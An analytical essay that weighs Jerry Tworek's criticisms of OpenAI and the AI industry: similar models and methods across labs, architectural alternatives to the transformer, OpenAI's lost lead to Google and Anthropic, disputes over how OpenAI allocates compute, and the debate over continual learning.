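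Good models often agree because they are often right, so a fair comparison has to remove that effect. In *Great Models Think Alike*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) take the observed agreement, subtract the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone, and divide by the largest value that difference could have. Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right should agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they agree 80% of the time, the score is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.43. The full method also uses the probabilities a model gives to each option. Across more than a hundred models, the more capable ones made more similar errors. Models used as judges also favoured models that resembled them, which is a concern for any company that checks one lab's model with another's.

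Errors in the tests may account for some of this pattern. Suppose the answer key for a 100-question test has 5 wrong answers, and two models both answer those questions correctly. The test counts these as identical mistakes. If each model also makes five real mistakes, unrelated to the other's, both will be marked wrong on about 5.3 questions on average, and they will give the same answer on about 97% of those. As models improve, errors in the key make up a larger share of their measured mistakes.

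These studies also tested models that predate Tworek's interviews, and they examined answers, while his complaint was mainly about research. Labs with quite different methods could produce similar answers because they all train on much the same web text, which includes the centuries-old metaphor of time as a river. Some labs also rely on the work of others, as Evans says of the Chinese ones. And a lab can spend years on an unusual idea that never reaches a product. One would expect similar answers if Tworek were right, but they would probably appear even if he were wrong.

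### Changes to the transformer

According to The Decoder, Tworek said the industry committed to the transformer six years ago and has been scaling it up since. Outsiders can only partly check this because the largest American labs keep the details of their best models secret, though OpenAI has described GPT-4 as a transformer and Google has said the same of Gemini 2.5. Labs that publish their designs have been changing attention, the step in which the model relates each word to earlier ones.

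Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons in each pass of attention, and one of 100,000 tokens needs about five billion. Linear-attention and state-space layers instead update a fixed-size summary with each new token, so their computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. But the summary loses detail, such as an exact phone number from 200 pages earlier, so hybrid models keep some full attention layers to look up such details.

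Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025) and Moonshot's Kimi Linear (October 2025) have three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. Moonshot reported that its design cut the memory needed for earlier text by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast at a length of a million tokens. IBM's hybrid Granite 4.0 models (October 2025) use nine state-space layers for each attention layer, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models also mix the two. Alibaba kept its hybrid design for Qwen3.5 in February 2026.

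The Chinese company MiniMax built its MiniMax-01 model, released in January 2025, with seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, then returned to full attention for M2 that October. Its researchers explained that such hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the usual tests but did worse on complex multi-step reasoning once the models got larger. M2 resembles its competitors because MiniMax tried an alternative and found it worse, a reason missing from Tworek's account of frightened, hurried labs.

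Another departure is the looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers more than once, so it does more computation with the same weights. Tworek wants a new architecture that lets a model spend more steps on harder problems, and looping is a modest step towards that. Artificial Analysis reports that Thinking Machines, an American neolab, released a looped transformer called Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026. It scored only 20 on the index, though that was a strong result for the number of weights it uses at a time.

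An ordinary language model adds one token after another, while a diffusion language model starts with a masked or scrambled passage and fills in many positions at once over several rounds. Google showed an experimental version, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. It scored 89.6% on a standard programming test, close to the 90.2% of the company's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but only 40.4% on a hard science test, where Flash-Lite scored 56.5%. Its advantage was speed, at nearly 1,500 tokens a second. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie et al., 2025) describes a diffusion model with 8 billion weights that was competitive with a Meta model of the same size.

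That 8-billion-weight model is still a transformer, so diffusion is better evidence that training recipes differ than that architectures do. Hybrids do differ in architecture, but they keep the stack of layers, next-token prediction and much of the usual training. Tworek accepted that the transformer could still improve, but said he was more interested in entirely new designs. By his standard, most of these models are variations on an existing design. They do show that labs were exploring more than "the same thing" suggests, though most of the published examples come from Chinese labs, chip and software companies, and neolabs. The main exception, Google's diffusion model, was an experiment.

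### The same recipe with different data

Tworek's claim is best supported for the training recipe, since RL for reasoning went from one lab's secret to common practice in months. But labs can follow the same steps and still end up with different models. Tworek described two ways the competition could go on Unsupervised Learning, according to Stellar Moments. If data drives progress, training for one skill trades off against another, and labs specialise. If research drives it, one breakthrough can improve a model at everything and put its lab ahead in every area. He didn't know which was happening.

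Edwin Chen had already made a case for specialisation on the same show, Unsupervised Learning, in a December 2025 episode with "Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging" in its title. Chen's company, Surge AI, sells training data to AI labs, which gives him a good view of what labs ask for but also a reason to stress how much their choice of data matters. This kind of divergence wouldn't satisfy Tworek, because his worry was about methods. One lab may buy more programming problems and another more medical ones while both use them in the same way. He told Effron that a hundred researchers who think the same thing are "essentially" one researcher. That is too harsh, because a hundred people can test a hundred versions of an idea, but none of them will find out whether a different idea would have been better.

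### Places to do something else

Tworek's remark that there is "almost nowhere" to work outside the mainstream is hard to reconcile with his own prospects. The Decoder's reporter thought he would fit in at Google DeepMind, LeCun's new company or Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, and noted that Tworek had hinted at having plenty of opportunities. In 2026, investors also backed several new labs that promised a different approach, including his own.

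He was an unusually sought-after researcher, though. Someone less famous could still work on new architectures at a university, where much of the research on state-space models began, or at one of the companies building hybrids. But a university can't offer the compute for a full-size test. MiniMax discovered the weakness in its hybrid design only at a larger scale, after it had already released a hybrid model.

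## The claim that Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled

Tworek credited OpenAI for the bets that put it ahead of Google but held it responsible for losing that lead. On Core Memory, he called Google's comeback "OpenAI's fumble". Business Insider quotes him arguing that a company with a lead and all of OpenAI's advantages "should always stay ahead".

Tworek also gave Google credit, saying it "did a lot of things right" and began to take large language models seriously after ChatGPT. By January 2026, he thought Google and OpenAI were "very, very close" in capability.

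Tworek declined to list OpenAI's mistakes. The Decoder paraphrases him as saying that the company moved too slowly and that departures are sometimes symptoms of deeper problems. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta or for Thinking Machines, the neolab of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati. But Mark Chen told Core Memory in November 2025 that before hiring anyone from OpenAI, Meta had approached half of his direct reports, and all of them had declined. He said that Meta, with about $10 billion a year to spend on recruiting, was bound to get someone.

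### How the lead changed hands

Google was ahead of OpenAI at first. Its researchers invented the transformer, and its London lab, DeepMind, built the champion Go program AlphaGo and the protein-folding program AlphaFold. Tworek agreed that Google had once led nearly all of machine learning, according to Stellar Moments. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since said that Google had a chatbot too and might have launched it a few months later, but that it "still had a lot of issues".

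By Tworek's rule, Google fumbled when OpenAI, a much smaller company, released a chatbot first, even though Google had the researchers, the money and a chatbot in development. But under that rule the leader is at fault whenever it loses its lead, so finding out whether OpenAI did badly or Google did well requires looking at what each company did.

Google declared a "code red" of its own over ChatGPT. In 2023 it merged its two AI divisions, DeepMind and Google Brain, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that the first Gemini model matched ChatGPT on a series of tests that December. But its public release went badly. Gemini produced pictures of black Vikings and Nazis, and a few months later Google's AI recommended glue as a pizza topping.

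Gemini 3 followed on 18 November 2025, and Google added it to its search engine the same day. The table compares it with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's model at the time, and with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December. Newer models have overtaken all three. Google reported the figures in the first two columns and OpenAI reported those in the last, so the test settings may differ.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
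|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields, without tools) | 37.5% | 26.5% | 34.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.9% | 88.1% | 92.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 31.1% | 17.6% | 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 76.2% | 76.3% | 80.0% |

Google led by a wide margin on two of the four tests but had no lead on the programming test. Within about three weeks, OpenAI was ahead again on three of the four.

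OpenAI's leaders had anticipated Gemini 3. Palazzolo (2025) reports in *OpenAI CEO Warns of 'Headwinds' From Resurgent Google* that Altman sent staff a memo in October, after OpenAI's researchers heard that Google had a model that seemed to have surpassed theirs. He told staff to expect a rough time but said that "we are catching up fast". On 1 December, he sent a "code red" memo telling them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

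Altman postponed several other projects to make room. Kahn and colleagues list advertising, a larger shopping service and, to a lesser extent, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for the user). The American Bazaar, citing the Financial Times, adds a personal assistant called Pulse. The code red was to last eight weeks and end with another big product update in late January. OpenAI had called code reds before, over DeepSeek and Anthropic, and its head of applications, Fidji Simo, said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months.

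ChatGPT was still far more popular, with over 800 million users a week. Gemini's app had 650 million a month, up from 450 million in July. A monthly count includes people who open an app only once a month, so the real gap was wider than the difference between these figures. In November, ChatGPT's website had about 5.8 billion visits and Gemini's about 1.4 billion, according to preliminary estimates from the web-traffic firm Similarweb.

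### Google's chips, cash and distribution

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, while OpenAI has relied mostly on Nvidia's. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs. It estimates that each of Google's newest chips costs the company about 44% less to own and run than Nvidia's equivalent and has about 10% less peak computing power. On those figures, Google pays about 62% (0.56 / 0.90) of what the same peak power would cost with Nvidia's chips.

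Patel and colleagues also say that OpenAI had got about 30% off its Nvidia chips because it could threaten to buy TPUs instead. If that discount applied to the same chips, OpenAI would have paid 70% of the full price against Google's 62%, so Google's cost would have been only about 11% lower. These figures are for a chip that was just arriving in late 2025, so they don't show what either company had paid to train its models up to then. Google, meanwhile, was short of electrical power, and arranging a contract with a new data-centre supplier could take it up to three years.

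Google also had tens of billions of dollars in cash and could pay for research out of the profits from its other businesses, while OpenAI had to keep raising money. OpenAI had the best-known product and a head start, but Tworek's phrase "all the advantages that OpenAI has" is too generous because Google was much richer.

Google has nine products with more than a billion users each, including Gmail, Chrome and YouTube. Evans argues that when chatbots look much the same to ordinary users, companies compete on brand and distribution instead, and he thinks this helps explain Gemini's gains in users. But Tworek was talking about the quality of the models, and putting a model into Gmail doesn't make it better at science questions. Evans also points out that the big platforms have plenty of their own data, which might improve a model, although nobody outside the labs knows by how much.

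### OpenAI's trouble with pre-training

The best evidence that OpenAI stumbled concerns pre-training. Google credited Gemini 3's gains to both pre-training and the later stages of training. The gains from pre-training surprised many people in the industry, who had expected little further improvement from that stage. The Information's *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* reported that OpenAI had recently struggled with pre-training.

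The trouble went back at least to a model known inside OpenAI as Orion. In *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*, a podcast episode that retells press reports, Bell says that OpenAI began training Orion in mid-2023 and meant it to become GPT-5. One training run reportedly cost $500 million. The model was only a little better than its predecessor and far more expensive to run, so OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and later withdrew it.

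OpenAI's progress in those years came largely from RL. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. *TPUv7*, by Patel and colleagues, says that since GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pre-training run that led to a widely used new model. Both articles come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, so neither independently confirms the other. Kahn and colleagues mention reports that many of OpenAI's large runs in 2025 produced nothing better than earlier models, but call them rumours.

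Remarks from OpenAI's leaders are more persuasive, because they had reason to play the problem down. In an autumn memo, Altman praised Google's recent work "in every aspect" and specifically mentioned pre-training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Braces for Turbulence as Google Surges*. A few days after Gemini 3 came out, Chen told Core Memory that he and Jakub Pachocki had spent the past half year "supercharging" pre-training and "building that muscle". He also said OpenAI already had unreleased models that performed as well as Gemini 3.

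In 2026, OpenAI finished pre-training a new base model, codenamed Spud, and shut its video app Sora partly to free computing power for it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Spud "a new pre-train" that drew on about two years of research, so OpenAI can't have neglected pre-training completely while releasing reasoning models.

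Even so, disappointing results don't necessarily mean OpenAI made a mistake. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that Google and Anthropic were also getting less than they hoped from their newest models. If OpenAI failed, it was in taking longer than Google to solve the problem.

Tworek's own project, reasoning research, may also have contributed to the problem. It competed with pre-training for people and chips, and its large gains must have made a better base model seem less urgent. If so, OpenAI fell behind in pre-training partly because it made the kind of bold bet Tworek wanted it to make more often. He might reply that a well-run lab should manage both reasoning research and pre-training.

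### Would OpenAI have kept its lead without these mistakes?

OpenAI seems to have lost its lead over Google both because OpenAI slowed down and because Google sped up. Anthropic also caught up, with less compute than OpenAI, a smaller team and hardly any consumer business. If Google had caught up mainly because of its chips, cash and distribution, labs without those advantages should have stayed behind.

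Anthropic is an imperfect comparison, because Google had invested in it and it trained its 2025 models partly on Google's TPUs. But Anthropic had to pay for those chips, and it had far less cash than Google. Its success makes it hard to believe that only a company of Google's size could have caught up with OpenAI.

The remaining explanations are OpenAI's mistakes and the general difficulty of keeping a lead in AI. If methods spread as quickly as Evans and others think, rivals would still have caught up with a well-run OpenAI, but later. Tworek believes that a lead in a new method compounds, so in his view OpenAI must have made serious mistakes to lose one. Google's advantage in late 2025 was brief, which supports Evans more than Tworek, though three weeks between two product releases is a small sample.

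Internal records could settle more of this by showing what OpenAI expected from each big pre-training run, how much compute it used, and whether the run failed because of avoidable errors or because nobody yet knew how to do better. Google's records would show whether it had found a better method or simply used more chips. Tworek would be right that OpenAI stumbled if it missed targets that Google met with similar resources, but Google's wealth would be the better explanation if it needed several times the compute.

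### Losing focus on coding

Tworek was more specific about coding on Unsupervised Learning, a week after the Core Memory episode. In Stellar Moments' summary, he says that OpenAI "really lost focus on coding for quite a while" because it was concentrating on its consumer product, and that it was now working hard to regain the market share it had lost as a result. He attributed Anthropic's success to its focus, which "can explain 95% of things". He knew Anthropic's founders from their time at OpenAI and remembered them as "always, always extremely fond of coding".

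Coding is the best example of a lead that OpenAI had and lost. OpenAI trained the model behind GitHub Copilot in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded. By late 2025, according to the investment firm Menlo Ventures, Anthropic had 40% of the market for AI models sold to businesses, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. That market includes much more than coding. OpenAI disputed the figures and pointed out that Menlo invests in Anthropic.

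Pachocki gave his own explanation on the same podcast in spring 2026. He said OpenAI had been working on coding products but that they were "secondary compared to our main priorities", according to The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He added that this didn't reflect the research organisation's priorities. He said most research went into future capabilities and had become increasingly separate from short-term product plans, and that OpenAI had since refocused its products on using those capabilities.

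The two men agree that OpenAI gave coding products too little attention, but Pachocki doesn't accept that its researchers lost interest in coding. Test results give each of them some support. In October 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic said was more than any other publicly available model, including OpenAI's first reasoning model. By November 2025 the gap had almost closed, with GPT-5.1 at 76.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%. Either OpenAI's researchers had never stopped working on code, as Pachocki says, or they had caught up. The test also doesn't measure much of what makes a coding tool pleasant to use, which is where a company's product priorities matter most.

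Tworek generalised from the coding story, saying that companies are "very bad at doing multiple hard things successfully". The blog post *How did OpenAI fumble its lead in AI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) makes the same argument about OpenAI as a whole, citing Sora, a planned hardware device and a little-used store for customised chatbots. Evans sums up OpenAI's strategy in 2025 as "everything, all at once, yesterday".

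Google doesn't fit this theory well, since it caught up while running a search engine, a video site, a phone operating system and a cloud business. Merging its two AI divisions did concentrate its research, and its other businesses had their own staff and revenue. OpenAI's side projects shared chips and management attention with its main models. A lack of focus therefore probably hurts a company more when compute is scarce. So 95% seems too high as a general figure, but Tworek's theory is still a good explanation of OpenAI's trouble in coding.

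### The three companies in December 2026

Anthropic is now ahead, with OpenAI second and Google third. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index and an OpenAI model second. Google's Gemini 4 is also among the strongest public models. The order has changed several times since Tworek's interviews and could change again with the next release.

Google has lost researchers too. It had paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, along with part of his start-up's team, but he left for OpenAI in June. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Hassabis has since given up running Google DeepMind to become chief scientist, a change that one speaker in the interview *Does Google even want to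 win at AI?* thought didn't "bode very well" for the company. Tworek might consider Shazeer's and Jumper's moves less important. According to Stellar Moments, he said that researchers who change labs rarely have the same impact at the new one, because so much depends on a lab's culture and structure.

Google still has its cash, its billions of users and its cheap chips. SemiAnalysis' *TPU InferenceX Full Steam* found that its newest TPUs deliver up to 50% more performance per dollar than comparable Nvidia chips. These advantages haven't kept Google ahead of OpenAI, but the chips bring in money from Anthropic, the company in first place. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Anthropic's agreement to rent 600,000 TPUs was worth $42 billion to Google.

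## The reported dispute over research direction and OpenAI's denial, from February 2026

On 3 February 2026, four weeks after Tworek resigned, the Financial Times reported on why he and two colleagues had left OpenAI, in an article also carried by the Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Ten current and former employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT. Tworek had described a general difficulty in his interviews, but the newspaper's sources described a quarrel with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

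### The stand-off with Pachocki

People close to Tworek said he had asked for more compute and staff for his work on continual learning, and that OpenAI's leaders had refused, which led to a stand-off with Pachocki. Others, whom the newspaper calls "people familiar with the dispute", said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing architecture was more promising. The article quotes neither man on the dispute, and it quotes Tworek only from his resignation memo.

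Tworek's friends may well know what he asked for, but they probably heard about the refusals from him. "People familiar with the dispute" could mean colleagues of Pachocki, bystanders, or some of the same friends. The Financial Times also does not report how much Tworek asked for, how much he already had, or when the leaders turned him down. Its description would fit a request for a fifth of OpenAI's research chips or for five engineers.

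The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different reasons for Tworek's exit. His complaint about commercial pressure is right if leaders refused because ChatGPT needed the chips. But if Pachocki refused because he thought the idea was worse than the alternative, he was doing his job as chief scientist. Tworek says Pachocki had backed him before, when RL was showing only faint signs of working. The two reasons could also both apply, since a doubtful idea is less likely to get chips when they are short.

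Several other people close to the company said that in recent months, researchers who didn't work on language models had often received no compute, or too little to test their ideas properly. People familiar with the matter said the teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the past year. A former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to do other research, but "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets".

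These statements support Tworek's general claim better than the stand-off does, because refusals across unrelated teams suggest a policy, while a dispute between two people can have many causes. But people who lost funding are more likely to talk to a reporter than people who got it.

### How OpenAI shares out compute

Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits", as they do at other large technology companies, according to the article. Mark Chen had said on Core Memory two months earlier that he and Pachocki re-rank the 300 or so projects every one to two months, then tell staff the priorities and allocate compute to match. He also said people were "very creative" in trying to make "backroom deals" for chips, which fits one Financial Times source's remark that research outside the central teams had become "increasingly political".

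Chen said the hardest decisions were about projects that OpenAI couldn't fund at the moment. He thought good leaders had to be clear about their priorities, and that other things could exist but had "to be clearly number two". The former senior employee who spoke of second-class citizens seems to have been describing the same ranking from lower in the company.

Pachocki explained his own approach on Unsupervised Learning in spring 2026. In The Transcript Desk's version, he said OpenAI explicitly reserves a large share of its compute for the most scalable methods, which it thinks do the most to make its models more intelligent. He admitted that this isn't always the most efficient use of the chips, which could speed up many smaller projects a little. But he thought a lab could easily spread itself too thin and fail at what mattered most. He sets priorities by asking whether researchers understand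 a method, whether it will scale, and whether they can build on it later.

Those are sensible questions, but they favour methods that researchers have already tried at scale. Suppose a convincing test of a new learning method needs 5,000 GPUs for a month, and the method's inventor gets 200. Even if the small test goes well, it won't show whether the method will scale, so it does little to strengthen her next application. Tworek had faced the same problem in the early years of RL.

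Pachocki also wanted to concentrate on the next model for the sake of OpenAI's own research. The company's researchers now relied on its models so much that the quality of the current one was starting to determine how fast the research went. He said research leaders normally try not to focus too much on immediate quality, but he now felt "a great sense of urgency" to use better models to speed up OpenAI's long-term projects.

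If he is right, even a lab with no customers should put its next model first for a while. This is a better defence of OpenAI than the need to beat Google. But there will always be a next model that could speed up everything else, so a lab can use the same argument to postpone indefinitely any project that doesn't contribute to that model.

### Chen's denial

Chen rejected the newspaper's account in a statement quoted in the article. He said that "long-term, foundational research" remained central to OpenAI and still took "the majority of our compute and investment", and that hundreds of projects started by researchers were exploring questions "beyond any single product". He argued that releasing products helps research by bringing feedback sooner. According to Dataconomy, Chen had told the company after Tworek left that he was excited about its plans for 2026 and its progress towards an "automated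 scientist".

Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications, gave a similar account, in which products follow research. Evans quotes her as saying that Pachocki and Chen "set the research direction for the long run", and that after months of work a researcher would message her about something "pretty cool" and ask how she was going to use it. But in the statement quoted, Chen doesn't deny that OpenAI refused Tworek's requests, or that teams working on other kinds of model had lost out.

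His claim about compute is easier to test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates AI companies' compute from press reports, financial filings and the companies' own disclosures. It estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D), including training, and $1.8 billion on running models for users, which puts R&D at about 74% of the total. In 2025 the split was roughly even, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026).

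Chen's claim is hard to believe if he meant all of OpenAI's compute. About half of that compute goes to users, so foundational research could use the majority only if it included nearly all R&D, even the training of the models OpenAI sells.

His claim is better supported if he meant the research organisation's compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about $500 million of the $5 billion went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. This is consistent with Chen's remark on Core Memory that OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for "training the actual artifact".

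Chen presented this exploration as something that set OpenAI apart from other big labs. But the same method puts final runs at only about 23% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest would not all count as foundational research, because companies also run many trials to prepare for their next model and train models that they never release. A failed attempt at a new GPT would count as exploration in these figures.

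### What counts as foundational research

The dispute depends largely on how one classifies research on language models. In the invented example below, OpenAI has 100 units of R&D compute.

| Use | Units |
|---|---|
| Final training of released models | 10 |
| Experiments for the next language model | 35 |
| Long-term research on language models | 50 |
| Research on other architectures and other kinds of model | 5 |

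Chen could truthfully say that most of the compute goes to long-term research, because the last two rows of the table add up to 55. But a researcher who wants to replace the transformer would have 5 units, shared with everyone else working on something different.

Chen was also describing how much OpenAI spends on such research, while the newspaper's sources were describing a change. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If the share for unusual research had fallen from 10% to 6% over that period, the amount would still have risen from $500 million to $540 million. OpenAI could then say it was spending more than ever on such work, even as the researchers doing it saw budgets for other research nearly double.

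OpenAI's internal records could settle most of this dispute. The most useful figures would be the compute each project received through 2025 and the share of requests that Chen and Pachocki approved, both split between projects to improve the existing kind of language model and projects to build something else. Tworek's own requests, with the replies, would show whether he wanted a modest amount of compute or a large share of the company's chips.

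None of these figures is public. Even the 2024 totals come from documents OpenAI prepared for investors in September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter. Epoch doesn't know how OpenAI distinguishes "training" from "research" in those documents.

In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described a round of departures as the company prepared to go public. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong, but Denain and Wu still had to estimate how much of it went on final training runs. A similar filing from OpenAI could show whether R&D takes most of its compute, but it probably wouldn't show what happened to unusual projects.

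### Andrea Vallone and Tom Cunningham

The Financial Times named two other people who had left over the change in strategy, but their reported complaints were quite different from Tworek's. Andrea Vallone led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress, according to TechBriefly (2026). She joined Anthropic in January. Two people familiar with her exit told the newspaper that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

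The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote of a "growing tension" between doing rigorous analysis and promoting the company. Cunningham made this complaint himself, so it is better evidence of why he left than the anonymous remarks about Vallone are of why she left.

Neither Vallone nor Cunningham is reported to have complained about compute. Vallone worked on OpenAI's most important product, so a shift of resources towards ChatGPT doesn't obviously explain her difficulty. Cunningham was worried about the independence of his research, which more chips wouldn't have protected. He also left about three months before the code red, so it can't have caused his departure.

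All three did work that could be inconvenient, or at least of little use, to a company trying to expand ChatGPT quickly, which may be why the newspaper grouped them together. But they were only three of OpenAI's thousands of employees, and only Tworek's case is about which kind of AI research the company should fund.

### The closing of Sora

The Financial Times's sources said in February that the Sora team was short of resources. OpenAI's later decisions support their account on this point, and are better evidence than anonymous recollections. In March 2026, Simo told staff that the company would concentrate on its core business and not be "distracted by side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). By early April, OpenAI had shut down both the Sora app and the model behind it, The Decoder reported.

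Greg Brockman explained the decision to Big Technology. He called the Sora models "incredible" but said they were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT reasoning models, and that OpenAI couldn't easily pursue both with limited compute. Its two top priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that could solve hard problems, and it didn't have enough compute even for those. OpenAI kept image generation, which was very popular in ChatGPT, and could keep improving it because it used the GPT architecture.

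OpenAI closed a consumer product, partly to free compute for pre-training a new base model. That doesn't quite fit the newspaper's summary that OpenAI was putting ChatGPT ahead of long-term research. The company seems to have preferred GPT models to products and research projects built differently. This is closer to Tworek's complaint about sameness than to the usual story of a company giving up science for profit.

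Sam Altman had earlier argued for the Sora research in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z. He bet that really great world models, which learn to predict how a scene or environment will change, would be "much more important to AGI than people think". Brockman said the choice was about "sequencing and timing", not relative importance, and that OpenAI would continue the Sora research for use in robotics.

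OpenAI may cut back work that its leaders still think is valuable. Its refusal to give Tworek more resources doesn't necessarily mean they considered continual learning unimportant. Pachocki has since called it "the key", though he expects to achieve it by improving the current kind of model. The robotics project shows that long-term research on other kinds of model was still possible at OpenAI, contrary to the strongest paraphrase of Tworek's complaint, though such work may still have been hard to get approved.

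### Brockman's case for one big bet

Brockman said the problem in AI was "too much opportunity". In his experience, almost any mathematically sound idea produces fairly good results with enough work. If most ideas look promising early on, a promising early result is a weak reason to fund a new method, and a lab has to turn down many projects that would have worked to some extent.

He defended concentration with an analogy from mathematics, saying that "The sum of random vectors is zero", but a group whose vectors are aligned can make progress. If 500 researchers each push the company one step in the same direction, it moves 500 steps. If each picks a direction at random, the pushes mostly cancel out, and the company typically ends up about 22 steps (the square root of 500) from where it started.

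This is a good description of training one enormous model, where everyone's work has to fit together, but a poor one of exploration, where one researcher's failure doesn't cancel out another's success. If 499 ideas fail and one replaces the transformer, the lab can keep that one and forget the rest. The result depends on how good the best idea is, and a lab is more likely to find an exceptional one if its researchers try different things. Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" when asked whether OpenAI might miss something by doubling down on text models.

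His argument about scarce compute also applies to other companies. Fortune reports that the established labs often complain that they don't have enough data-centre capacity for blue-sky research. But OpenAI probably had more compute than any of its rivals at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, against 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic, though the margin of error is wide enough that DeepMind may have had more.

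OpenAI also committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. One per cent of that is $500 million, about as much as it spent on the final training runs of all the models in Epoch's 2024 estimate. Even if half the budget goes to serving users, a small part of the rest could pay for a large test of an unusual idea. But Brockman said that deciding how to allocate compute was becoming more painful. Since the shortage has persisted after the budget tripled, it has more to do with priorities than with a lack of chips.

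### Fewer bets, with some room for managers

OpenAI continued to narrow its work. In May it put Brockman in charge of the merged teams for ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and its service for outside developers, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences*. By August it was also winding down its Atlas web browser and a partnership with Disney, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reported, though it was still pursuing custom chips, consumer devices and humanoid robots. Brockman told Stratechery in September that with so much to do and so little compute, "you've got to focus".

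That interview accompanied the release of Astra, which Brockman called "a huge step forward". It was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. Astra supports Pachocki's reported view that the existing approach still had a lot to offer, but it can't show how Tworek's approach would have done with similar resources.

Chen told Latent Space in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), an interview published in June, that he and Pachocki were giving more direct instructions about compute than before. Each research organisation contributed three to five bets to the main plan, and those bets got large blocks of compute. He named three organisations, for pre-training, RL, and alignment and post-training. If there were no others, OpenAI had nine to fifteen main bets, compared with the roughly 300 projects on its spreadsheet.

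Chen also said that managers had flexible pools of compute for ideas they believed in. He said researchers could change their leaders' minds with "cold hard evidence", and that several parts of the main plan had begun as projects nobody at the top was steering. Someone in Tworek's old job could presumably use such a pool to start work on continual learning without asking Pachocki, but would probably still have to persuade him to make it one of the main bets in order to test it at full scale.

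## The scientific disagreement about whether models must keep learning

The reported quarrel over compute was also a scientific disagreement, and Tworek and Pachocki each explained their side to Jacob Effron on Unsupervised Learning. Pachocki's interview came out on 9 April 2026, ten weeks after Tworek's. They agree that a model has to learn from experience. Tworek thinks today's models can't do this properly, while Pachocki thinks they already do it to some extent and that OpenAI's existing methods will make them much better at it.

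### Tworek's case

Tworek said of models trying to solve problems, "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly," according to The Decoder. A user can paste in the error message or try another prompt, but he didn't see a very good way for the model to update "its beliefs and its internal knowledge" after a failure. He wouldn't call a model AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck.

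In Stellar Moments' summary, Tworek says there are "basically no limits" to how far pre-training and RL, the methods he had worked on, can improve a model at the things its developers train it to do. But he thought models' performance on problems unlike those in their training was "probably not that great". More RL might fix that, but he leaned towards thinking something new was needed, partly because the usual remedy, collecting data on each weakness, is slow.

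RL also needs a score, and many activities don't provide one quickly. An author may wait years to learn whether a book was good, and a founder may wait five or ten years to learn whether an early decision was wise or lucky. Tworek's other example was an experienced surgeon who goes against established practice, does something nobody has done before, and succeeds. He believed a model could eventually do the same if it had enough time and chances to try, but he didn't know how long that would take with current architectures.

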